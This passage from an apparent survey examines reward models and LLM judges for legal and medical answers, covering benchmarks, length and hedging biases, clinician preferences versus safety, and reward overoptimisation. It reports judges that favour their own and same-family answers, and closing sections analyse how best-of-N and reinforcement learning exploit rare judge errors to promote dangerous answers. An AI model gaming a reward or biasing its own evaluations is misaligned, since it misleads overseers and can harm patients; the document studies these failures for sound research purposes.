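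Of the 1,220 pairs the rule produced, 957 depend on whether the model should have answered at all, while only 56 depend on correctness and 38 on completeness. LRB therefore mainly tests whether a judge can tell when the evidence is sufficient, which requires careful reading more than knowledge of Victorian law.

Most of the judges in this study scored an answer by the log-probability of the model producing it, summed over all its tokens, rather than with a scoring head or a written verdict. Each token adds a negative number, so long answers tend to score lower. In LRB, abstentions have about 11 tokens and substantive answers about 100. If every token had a log-probability of −0.5, an abstention would score −5.5 and a substantive answer −50, regardless of what was in the passages. To reduce this effect on LRB, the researchers divided the score by the answer's length.

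They also rewrote the pairs so that the two answers had similar lengths. Ministral-8B, a small general model, expanded the correct abstentions to two or three sentences. Where abstaining was the mistake, it replaced the abstention with a confident answer written without looking at the passages. They then trained judges by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The table gives results for Ministral-8B as the judge on 280 rewritten pairs held out from training. The general pairs also test whether the passages support the answers, but are not about law.

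| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| 940 legal pairs | 61.9 |
| 1,600 general pairs | 67.6 |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0 |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8 |
| General pairs, and legal pairs with balanced lengths | 84.9 |

Before the rewriting, general pairs helped more than legal ones, and adding the legal pairs to them brought no further gain. Balancing the lengths made a far larger difference, and the best combination beat the untrained model by 25.6 points. Some of this gain may be an artefact, because Ministral-8B rewrote both the training and test pairs from the same instructions, so a judge could do well by learning to recognise the style of the invented answers. Gemma 2-2B, a model from another family, improved by 19.6 points, but it trained on the same rewritten text, so its gain does not rule this out.

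The baseline on LRB was also weak, because it was an untrained small model scored by its log-probabilities. *LegalRewardBench* instead prompted its general judges to reason and give a verdict, and a large general model prompted that way might start well above 59.3. An earlier version, *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues), nevertheless describes a similar gain of 25.5 points in its abstract as an improvement over "general-purpose judges".

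In an experiment more relevant to domain models, the researchers trained Ministral-8B on only the preferred answers, using the same questions and settings. On 156 test pairs, its accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 58.3%, while training on the comparisons with DPO raised it to 91.7%. The gap would probably be smaller in a fairer test, because a domain model is trained on far more legal text than this small dataset contains, and DPO optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. Still, the result suggests that training on legal text may not be a substitute for training on legal preferences.

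Models produced all the labels behind these figures. When three other models relabelled the answers, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed, so the labels don't depend much on the choice of model. But models can share the same mistakes, and no lawyer checked the labels.

### From Australian criminal law to American housing law

Both benchmarks cover mainly one legal system, so a judge that did well on either might fail elsewhere. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* tested its trained judges on two sets of American legal questions. The first has 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute. Ministral-8B's score on these rose from 54.2% to 70.4%.

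Before training, Ministral-8B answered "yes" almost every time. It was right on all the questions where the correct answer was "yes" and on 0.3% of those where it was "no". After training, it no longer gave the same answer regardless of the statute. Its accuracy rose to 74.2% on the "no" questions but fell to 60.7% on the "yes" questions. Two larger Qwen models gained only 2.6 and 2.2 points from similar training, so Ministral-8B may have improved so much largely because it started out so poor.

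The second set has 117 questions from the American bar exam, with more complicated disputes. Ministral-8B improved by 4.3 points, or five questions, which is well within the margin of error. One Qwen model gained 0.8 points and the other gained nothing. The ability to check an answer against a statute the judge is given may carry over from one country to another, but these results offer little evidence that the legal reasoning did. A firm that wanted to use a judge trained on Chinese or Australian law would have to retest it on questions from its own jurisdiction.

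## How well do reward models judge medical answers?

Researchers have often checked automatic judges against physicians, but fewer have directly tested whether medical training makes a model a better judge. On many tasks, the best general models agree with physicians about as closely as physicians agree with each other. The few comparisons between medical and general judges of similar size show no advantage for the medical ones, but none includes a merged model.

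### Answers about medical images

In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models as judges of answers about medical images, such as scans and tissue slides. They took questions from five public datasets and kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Medical professionals then vetted the questions, leaving 1,026 that cover 13 parts of the body. Twelve models answered these questions, and each test item pairs two of their answers, chosen at random.

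Three general practitioners, each with four or five years of experience, chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. They did not judge safety separately, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that clinicians' preferences may be a poor guide to it.

OpenAI's o1 had the highest agreement with the practitioners, at 68.86%. Qwen2-VL-72B reached 65.27%, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 64.99% with about a tenth as many weights. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

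It is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judges' errors. Ding and colleagues rechecked 84 uncertain items and report that at least two of the three experts agreed every time, which is inevitable with only two possible answers. Their more useful finding is that all three experts agreed completely on most of the dimensions.

Some of the scores also look unreliable. GPT-4o's overall score is 52.06, but its scores for the 13 body parts average about 56. Several models score 62.75% on images of feet, which would fit 32 correct out of 51 but is impossible with the 80 cases listed. Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight.

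### Finding the wrong step

A medical answer can reach the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning. In an example from *MedPRMBench*, step 5 of the reasoning contains an invented blood-test result. Later steps rely on that result, yet the answer correctly identifies an immature teratoma, a type of tumour. A judge that checked only the diagnosis would miss the invented result, whereas a process reward model scores every step.

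The benchmark tests such models on 6,500 questions from medical exams and case reports. Each question comes with a correct chain of reasoning and a corrupted copy generated by language models. The copies contain errors of 14 types, which physicians reviewed. When physicians independently labelled a sample of steps, they agreed on 84.7% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.69).

The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. The first is high only if the judge flags most of the wrong steps and most of the steps it flags are wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4, the highest of the 20 models the developers tested by prompting. It caught 79.0% of the wrong steps but also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

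The developers then trained Qwen3-8B on another 6,870 questions with the same kinds of errors. This raised its score from 57.5 with prompting alone to 86.6. The trained model caught 75.7% of wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of correct ones. It might do less well on mistakes that models make naturally, since the test errors came from the same process as the training errors. The table shows how often it caught each type of error.

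| Error in the step | Caught (%) |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5 |
| Alternatives dismissed | 96.8 |
| Misleading detail inserted | 95.5 |
| Redundant step | 94.6 |
| Circular argument | 91.5 |
| Invented finding | 86.4 |
| Overconfident claim | 86.3 |
| Too few possible diagnoses considered | 84.9 |
| Patient's circumstances ignored | 81.0 |
| Cause and effect, or order in time, reversed | 73.6 |
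| Contradiction | 71.3 |
| Missing safety check | 68.8 |
| Wrong medical fact | 67.2 |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4 |

Two of the three worst results are for omissions. If an answer fails to ask about allergies, the omission leaves no false sentence for the judge to flag. Wrong medical facts do appear in the text, but recognizing them requires medical knowledge, so a medical domain model should help most with these errors.

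More training data on a particular error also helped the judge catch it. With training sets of equal size, including questions with missing safety checks raised the share of missing checks that the judge caught by 20.2 points, but it also slightly increased false alarms. Without physicians' review of the training data, the share of wrong steps caught fell by 6.6 points, and the judge raised a false alarm on 5.6% of fully correct chains instead of 2.1%. Merging is meant to save experts this kind of work, so a merged judge would have to make up for the missing review.

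Training on mathematics only partly substituted for training on medicine. Of three process reward models trained on mathematics, the best scored 62.7 on the medical reasoning chains and detected 31.7% of wrong steps. The other two detected about 5%.

### Agreement with physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. To check this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They cite a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the question, so the grader was near the top of the human range.

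Macro F1 is a better measure here than simple agreement because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which limits how closely any grader can agree with them. Differences in how strict each physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with incomplete context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the medicine was uncertain. A developer could therefore get somewhat more consistent labels by giving the labellers fuller cases, although Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the disagreement.

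Nearly all the cases had only two graders, so a disagreement doesn't show which one was right. Borgohain and Mariathas also don't establish how well GPT-4.1 does on the cases where physicians disagree, which are the ones a hospital would most want help with.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested three large general models on five tasks in which physicians had scored written answers about diagnosis and treatment. The models scored the answers using the same rubrics. On three tasks, the best model agreed with physicians as much as they agreed with each other, or slightly more. On the other two, its agreement was lower than theirs, at 87% against 92% for published diagnostic puzzles and 84% against 95% for decisions about managing patients.

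No single model was reliable across all five. On a set of diagnostic cases marked out of 19, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer couldn't safely assume that a judge that did well on one medical task would do well on another.

Buckley and colleagues then used a LoRA adapter to train a smaller general model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. The model's agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points and matched the physicians' agreement with one another on three of the five tasks. On the cases marked out of 19, training on scores for 93 answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

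This is a strong alternative to merging. Li and colleagues used 400 labelled pairs just to choose λ, whereas here fewer than a hundred scores produced a large gain without a medical model. However, the adapter probably learned how strictly a particular panel marks as well as what makes a good answer, so a new task or panel would need new scores. The gain also depended on the measure. On emergency-department cases, agreement rose but Cohen's kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

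Models and experts can differ a lot in how strictly they grade. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of rubric criteria as met, while two groups of experts marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The difference affected the tested models' scores more than their ranking, so it would matter mainly to a clinic that uses a fixed pass mark.

In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of language models scored health assistants on six dimensions. Its scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 93% of the time on its best dimension and 79% on its worst, clinical safety. Clinicians' scores were within one point of each other between 63% and 93% of the time. Agreement within a point is a lenient standard, since one point may separate a safe answer from an unsafe one.

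*MedKIT* (2026) found that two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.76 on one task and 0.62 on another. Many of the remaining disagreements between judges and clinicians were about whether two treatments counted as equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that LLM judges have moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but that agreement varies widely between tasks, rubrics and models.

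### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge that agrees well with physicians on average may still favour certain authors. This bias is hard to measure by counting how often a model prefers its own answers, because those answers may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the judge.

They had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For every answer, the bias is

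D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it)

Rank 1 is best. If the other judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and its author ranks it 2, D is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The quality of the answer cancels out because they all rank the same text.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It stayed about the same when Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric, and fell only slightly when they revealed who wrote each answer. The judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it used. In 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

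The measure can understate a strong model's bias. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, and Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked them first. Its bias of 0.97 places was therefore close to the largest it could have shown.

Judges also seem to favour the other model in their family. The eight models came in pairs from four families, and judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect on the other model's answer. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, including the other model's would have roughly halved the bias, to about 0.6 places. Combined with the average for judges' own answers, the family average implies that a judge moves the other model's answer up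 by about 1.15 places, almost as much as its own.

This matters for merging because the composed reward model and the policy are likely to come from the same model family. A bias toward the family's style can do harm when the judge compares several answers from one policy and some are more typical of the family than others. A bonus that every answer gets equally makes no difference. For example, if a policy usually says that the two cold medicines are safe together, perhaps only one of its 16 answers warns about the double dose. A judge with the same tendency may score the usual answer higher, and reinforcement learning would then make that answer even more common.

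The bias would also distort a comparison between policies from different families. A developer who used the same judge to train and test a policy could get an inflated score. A judge from another family would be a useful check, even if it were too expensive to use throughout training.

Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers, so the study doesn't show which was right when a judge and the rest of the panel disagreed. The study also tested models that write out a ranking, so its conclusions may not apply to reward models with a scoring head.

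Buckley and colleagues checked their three large judges on four of their tasks and found no systematic self-preference. Their judges scored each answer, which may explain the difference. When Ansari and colleagues compared rubric scores instead of ranks, the bias was also inconsistent. Some judges scored their own answers more generously than the other judges did, and some more harshly.

### Do medical models judge better than general ones?

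The image and step-by-step benchmarks tested medical and general models of similar size as judges. The table shows percent agreement with practitioners for the image benchmark and PRMScore for the step-by-step benchmark.

| Benchmark and model size | Medical models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 7–9 billion weights | 51.3–55.6 (four models) | 51.2–65.0 (13 models) |
| Ding and colleagues, 40 billion weights | 57.8 (MedDr) | 59.4 (InternVL2-40B) |
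| *MedPRMBench*, 8–9 billion weights | 46.8–57.9 (five models) | 57.5 (Qwen3-8B) |

The medical models had no advantage in either benchmark, but their age partly explains their image results. Among the smaller models, the general ones averaged 56.9% and the medical ones 54.2%. Three general models account for most of that difference, and two of the three are newer than any of the medical models. LLaVA-Med and the general model LLaVA-1.5, both from 2023, scored almost the same (54.8% and 54.4%).

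On medical reasoning steps, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B had about the same PRMScore as the general Qwen3-8B but caught far fewer wrong steps (39.9% against 60.4%). Meditron3-8B caught only 9.7%, because it accepted nearly every step. Its PRMScore of 46.8 is not far above the 38.5 a judge would get by calling every step correct.

Meditron3-8B and UltraMedical, another medical model in the test, are both based on Llama 3.1 8B, but UltraMedical scored almost ten points higher. The details of medical training evidently matter. *MedPRMBench* gives no score for a general Llama 3.1 8B prompted in the same way, so it doesn't show whether medical training made either model a better judge.

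One comparison using the same base model favours medical training. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 medical image questions, using outputs from the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B as targets, and its agreement with the practitioners rose from 52.2% to 57.5%. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the larger model supplied answers or verdicts, and some of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model. The newer general version, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 65.0% without this training.

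A domain model also needs knowledge that the general judge lacks, and an older medical model may not have it. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on decisions drawn from hospital records. The medical MedGemma-27B scored 66.7%, while the general Qwen3-8B scored 75.3% with less than a third as many weights. A language model graded these answers, and the test didn't measure how well the models judge answers themselves. Still, a developer should check that a medical model has more medical knowledge than the general judge before merging the two.

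The merging proposal depends on a medical model's knowledge improving a general judge that already works, but nobody has measured whether it does. A first test would take little work with the chains in *MedPRMBench*, because each correct chain and its corrupted copy can serve as a preference pair. A developer could merge UltraMedical with the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, use pairs from the training questions to choose λ, and then check whether the merged judge is better than the original at rejecting chains that contain a wrong medical fact.

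## Do experts' preferences measure safety and correctness?

The studies that compared judges with physicians and lawyers mostly treated the experts' choices as correct. But an expert who picks the better of two answers weighs accuracy, danger, completeness and readability together, and a reward model trained on those choices learns the same weighting. If physicians give safety too little weight, even a judge that agrees with them perfectly could steer a policy towards unsafe answers.

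### Do clinicians choose the safer answer?

The most direct evidence comes from *Preferred, Not Safer*, in which Fay Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and also rated answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe answers.

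In 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician both chose between the answers and rated them. The table shows, in percent, how the chosen answer's ratings compared with the rejected answer's. The last column leaves out ties.

| Criterion | Chosen answer better | Tie | Chosen answer worse | Better, when ratings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 93 |
| Accuracy | 61.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 | 97 |
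| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7 | 41.3 | 4.0 | 93 |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5 | 39.1 | 2.4 | 96 |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one in 46.0% of cases. Most of those cases were ties, and the chosen answer was less safe in only 4.0%. A tie can occur even when the clinician considers safety. If both answers warn about the double dose of acetaminophen, the clinician has to choose on other grounds.

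Ties still matter in training because the reward model learns from every pair to favour whatever distinguishes the chosen answer. In about two pairs out of five, that was something other than the clinician's harmlessness rating. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer was rated no better on any of the criteria.

In a training set of 50,000 pairs, the 4.0% would amount to 2,000 pairs that teach the reward model to prefer the more harmful answer. The true rate could be higher, because a clinician who likes an answer overall may rate it generously on everything (the halo effect). Ratings from a second clinician who hadn't made the choice would help show how large this effect is.

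Elhassan and colleagues corrected their ranking of models by reversing every choice that contradicted the same clinician's ratings for harmlessness or accuracy. A developer could reverse or drop such choices in training pairs too. This would affect at most 6.1% of the pairs and leave the ties unchanged.

### Are the preferred models less safe?

The study's comparison of whole models is weaker because the models did not all answer the same questions. Those that can read images received complex image cases more often. On electrocardiograms, 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on which cases it received.

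The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the share of harmful answers, but the 12 models in its main table give about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. The study covers 13 models, but the missing one can't explain the gap, because the reported rank correlation is −0.64 and no thirteenth model could make the table's rank correlation more negative than about −0.26. It is also unclear what the minus sign means. Popular models were safer if the reported correlation uses preference scores, but less safe if it uses rank numbers, with 1 for the most popular.

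The paper's conclusion contrasts the clinicians' favourite model, which had a harmful-answer rate of 18.0%, with a "more conservative" one at 7.2%. The safer model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranks second by preference. The two preference scores are so close (0.82 and 0.73) that clinicians would be expected to choose the favourite over Gemini only about 52% of the time. The contrast doesn't show that clinicians favour dangerous models, but it suggests that their preferences can fail to reflect a large difference in safety. The two models may have been tested on different cases, which would make their harm rates less comparable.

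### What else decides the choice?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from three groups of answer features. They scored each prediction with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness ratings scored 0.551, "surface" features scored 0.588, and signs of refusal or referral to a doctor scored close to 0. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives the paper's headline shares, 51.6% for surface features and 48.3% for safety.

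The groups of features largely carry the same information, so these shares do not mean that surface features decided half of the choices. With all the features together, the pseudo-R² was 0.731, far less than 1.139, the sum of the groups' separate values. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raised the pseudo-R² by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raised it by about 0.14.

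"Surface" is also a misleading name, because the group includes the clinicians' ratings for clarity and completeness as well as length. An incomplete answer can be dangerous, as when one about cold medicine leaves out the overlapping acetaminophen. The negligible result for refusals and referrals is hard to interpret because few answers contained either.

Clinicians also give reasons other than accuracy for their preferences. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 choices from clinicians who had asked their own questions. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of these choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. (The abstract says that clarity also came up more often than accuracy, but the results section ranks accuracy second.) Clinicians may not have mentioned accuracy when both answers were accurate.

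They may also have had too little time to check it. The median evaluation took 55 seconds, but reading both answers in full would take several minutes, since the median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. Yet formatting and length had little effect on which models did well. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the model ratings for both, the new ratings correlated at 0.96 with the originals.

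Length had a larger effect in law. Yang and colleagues used legal drafts of three quality levels. They later brought back some of their lawyers for 300 comparisons, regenerating the weaker draft in each to reverse which draft was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better drafts was associated with length, but caution that this isn't necessarily a bias, since careful legal analysis may need more words.

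Their drafts also provide little evidence about correctness. To create the quality levels, they told a language model to vary its analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. Lawyers who recognise a deeper analysis may not notice if it misstates the law.

### What does one score mean when experts disagree?

Suppose 60% of physicians prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, whatever the reason for the split. The physicians may all be unsure, follow different national guidelines, or disagree about how much discomfort a longer life is worth. In each case, best-of-N would always choose A.

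When experts disagree because the evidence is uncertain, a good answer should state that uncertainty. When they disagree because the choice depends on values, it should explain both options and leave the decision to the patient.

If practice differs between countries, a single score can be badly wrong. Suppose 60% of the labels come from a country where 90% of physicians prefer A, and the rest from one where 90% prefer B. Then 58% of all labels favour A, which gives a gap of 0.32 in its favour. In the second country, the gap should be 2.20 in favour of B. Putting the country in the prompt would let the reward model learn both countries' preferences, if the labels cover both. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), physicians reviewed 80 HealthBench cases adapted for Japan, and some of the scoring criteria had to change.

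Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases overall. Borgohain and Mariathas found the most disagreement, 30.0%, on criteria about seeking more context. A reward model trained on such labels would get an inconsistent signal about when to ask a question, even though asking is often the safest response to missing information. Some disagreement may also be random. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

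In law, annotators for *JUDGEBERT* (2025) judged whether a simplified legal text had kept its legal meaning. They agreed only 25.96% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.10. The paper attributes this to the task leaving room for interpretation. When three legal experts marked 50 answers for *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, their marks had an average correlation of 0.70. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a single score makes more sense for exam answers than for whether a simplified text kept its legal meaning.

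### One score or several?

A reward model could instead give separate scores for accuracy, harm, grounding (whether the sources support the answer) and abstention (whether the model was right to answer or decline). An answer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it can state the correct adult dose but be dangerous because the patient is three years old, or state the law correctly but cite a case that doesn't support it. When a model declines to answer, it makes no claim to check for accuracy.

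Narrower questions can also make experts more consistent. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), lawyers first rated whole answers on a five-point scale, then scored each point in an answer separately, which improved their agreement on correctness by 11%. For *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), annotators compared pieces of legal reasoning separately for helpfulness and factual correctness, so a developer can see when the more helpful reasoning is less accurate.

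The best evidence against separate scores comes from Yang and colleagues. Rankings based on lawyers' overall preferences had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended quality ranking, compared with 0.150 for rankings based on rubric scores. On about three-quarters of the criteria, drafts of different quality received the same score. The rubrics may have been a poor match for the differences between the drafts, and length probably helped the overall preferences match the intended ranking. Still, a list of criteria can miss qualities that a lawyer notices when reading the whole draft. A developer might therefore keep an overall preference score and add separate scores for the most serious errors.

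Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number, so someone has to decide how to weight the separate scores. Jin and colleagues, whose medical reward model scores each dimension separately, divide the quality of an answer's content into five parts, one for accuracy and four for completeness and relevance. A language model scores each part from 1 to 5, and by default all the parts have equal weight. An answer with 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would then get 21 points and count as a better training example than an answer with 4 for everything, which would get 20.

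Giving accuracy three times the weight would reverse the result, to 23 against 28. But under any fixed set of weights, enough completeness can still make up for some amount of error. A strict order of priority, like the one in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, prevents this by using completeness only to break ties. However, a trivial difference in the first criterion then outweighs a huge difference in the second. A developer could also set a minimum score for safety and rank only the answers that pass, but experts would have to choose that minimum.

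Averaging weights, as DogeRM does, doesn't produce separate scores, because the merged model keeps the general judge's single scoring head. A developer who wanted separate scores could start from a general judge with several heads, or keep several judges and combine their scores.

### Helpfulness against caution

The trade-off is clearest in the reward for saying "I don't know." *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes TruthRL, a method that sets separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. Suppose a correct answer gets 1, an abstention 0 and an error −c, so that choosing c means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a model is right with probability p, its average reward for answering is p − c(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 1, its probability of being right must be more than 50%, and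 with c = 100, more than 99%.

Current models may not respond to such penalties unless trained to. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them abstain. The questions included some from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the models still almost never abstained and soon scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. The paper suggests that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because it can treat abstention as unhelpful.

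More caution isn't always safer. A patient with chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance now," and qualifications could delay that. Lawyers also expect an adviser to take a position, and Yang and colleagues included willingness to do so in their definition of quality. The reward should favour caution when the model is likely to be wrong or the patient's details are missing, so the judge must be able to detect those situations.

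General judges tend to score hedged answers lower, even when the hedging is justified. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five general reward models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The five included the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which would be natural starting points for a medical or legal merge.

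Several of the newer models also penalised long answers, probably because their developers had tried to remove the usual bias towards length. They sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A merged judge could also inherit this bias against length and give lower scores to the detailed answers that clinicians in *MedArena* said they valued.

If the earlier approximation for the unchanged head holds, a merge with λ = 0.35 would keep 65% of the general judge's penalty for hedging. If that penalty is 1.0, the hybrid of the general judge's head and the medical model's layers would have to score the cautious answer at least 1.86 (0.65 / 0.35) higher than the unhedged one to cancel the remaining penalty. Medical texts contain many qualified statements, so a medical model might raise the cautious answer's score, but nobody seems to have tested this.

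Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They averaged the final features for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They removed that direction from the features before the head computed the score. Afterwards, the models preferred a direct answer on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and a hedged one where they had not. The method also worked for length bias, but sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user) was harder to remove. Merging changes the features, so a developer would probably have to find the direction again in the merged model, using medical or legal examples.

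## What happens when a model is optimised against the reward?

Optimising against a judge that ranks most answers correctly can still produce a harmful policy. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour answers with high scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it. As a developer optimises harder for the score, more of the favoured answers are overrated. A flaw that lowers the judge's benchmark score by a few points can therefore have a much larger effect on the policy.

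### How selection finds rare errors

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers to the cold-medicine question are dangerous, and the judge gives them its highest scores because they sound confident. It ranks all the other answers perfectly. If we draw two answers at random, exactly one is dangerous 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of the time, so the judge's pairwise accuracy is about 96%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91.81% on *LegalRewardBench* with the help of reference answers.

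Without the judge, the patient would have received a dangerous answer 2% of the time. Best-of-N will return a dangerous answer whenever any of the N candidates is dangerous. If the candidates are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 28% for 16 candidates and 73% for 64.

Average quality can rise even as dangerous answers become more common. Suppose experts would give a typical safe answer 5 out of 10, the best safe answer among 16 candidates 8, and a dangerous answer 0. Without the judge, 98% of answers are safe and the average is 0.98 × 5 = 4.9. With it, only 72% are safe, but the average is 0.72 × 8 = 5.8. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the judge had helped.

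Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because each time a dangerous answer gets a high score, the policy becomes more likely to produce similar answers. Training also moves the policy towards answers unlike those the judge learned from, and Pan and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift a reward model's score substantially.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying people to judge every answer. They treated the scores of a reward model with six billion weights as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those pairs to train and test smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. When they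 optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold model's score first rose and then fell.

To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far a policy had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the old one, then average over the new policy's answers. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-N, it depends only on N:

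KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, measured as the change from the starting policy, follows one of two formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula for the reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

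With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-N rises to 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 when N is about 147, and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. These values of α and β are invented, but the shape of the curve is typical. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

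Larger reward models and more training pairs both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many pairs helped, but going through the same pairs four times didn't. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, though they didn't overoptimise more.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that true quality then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score:

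variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of quality, three-quarters of every gain in reward is a real gain in quality, and further optimisation never lowers quality. The gold scores did fall, so the smaller models' errors must have been more damaging than this kind of noise. The cold-medicine judge makes such damaging errors, which are rare, large and concentrated in one kind of answer.

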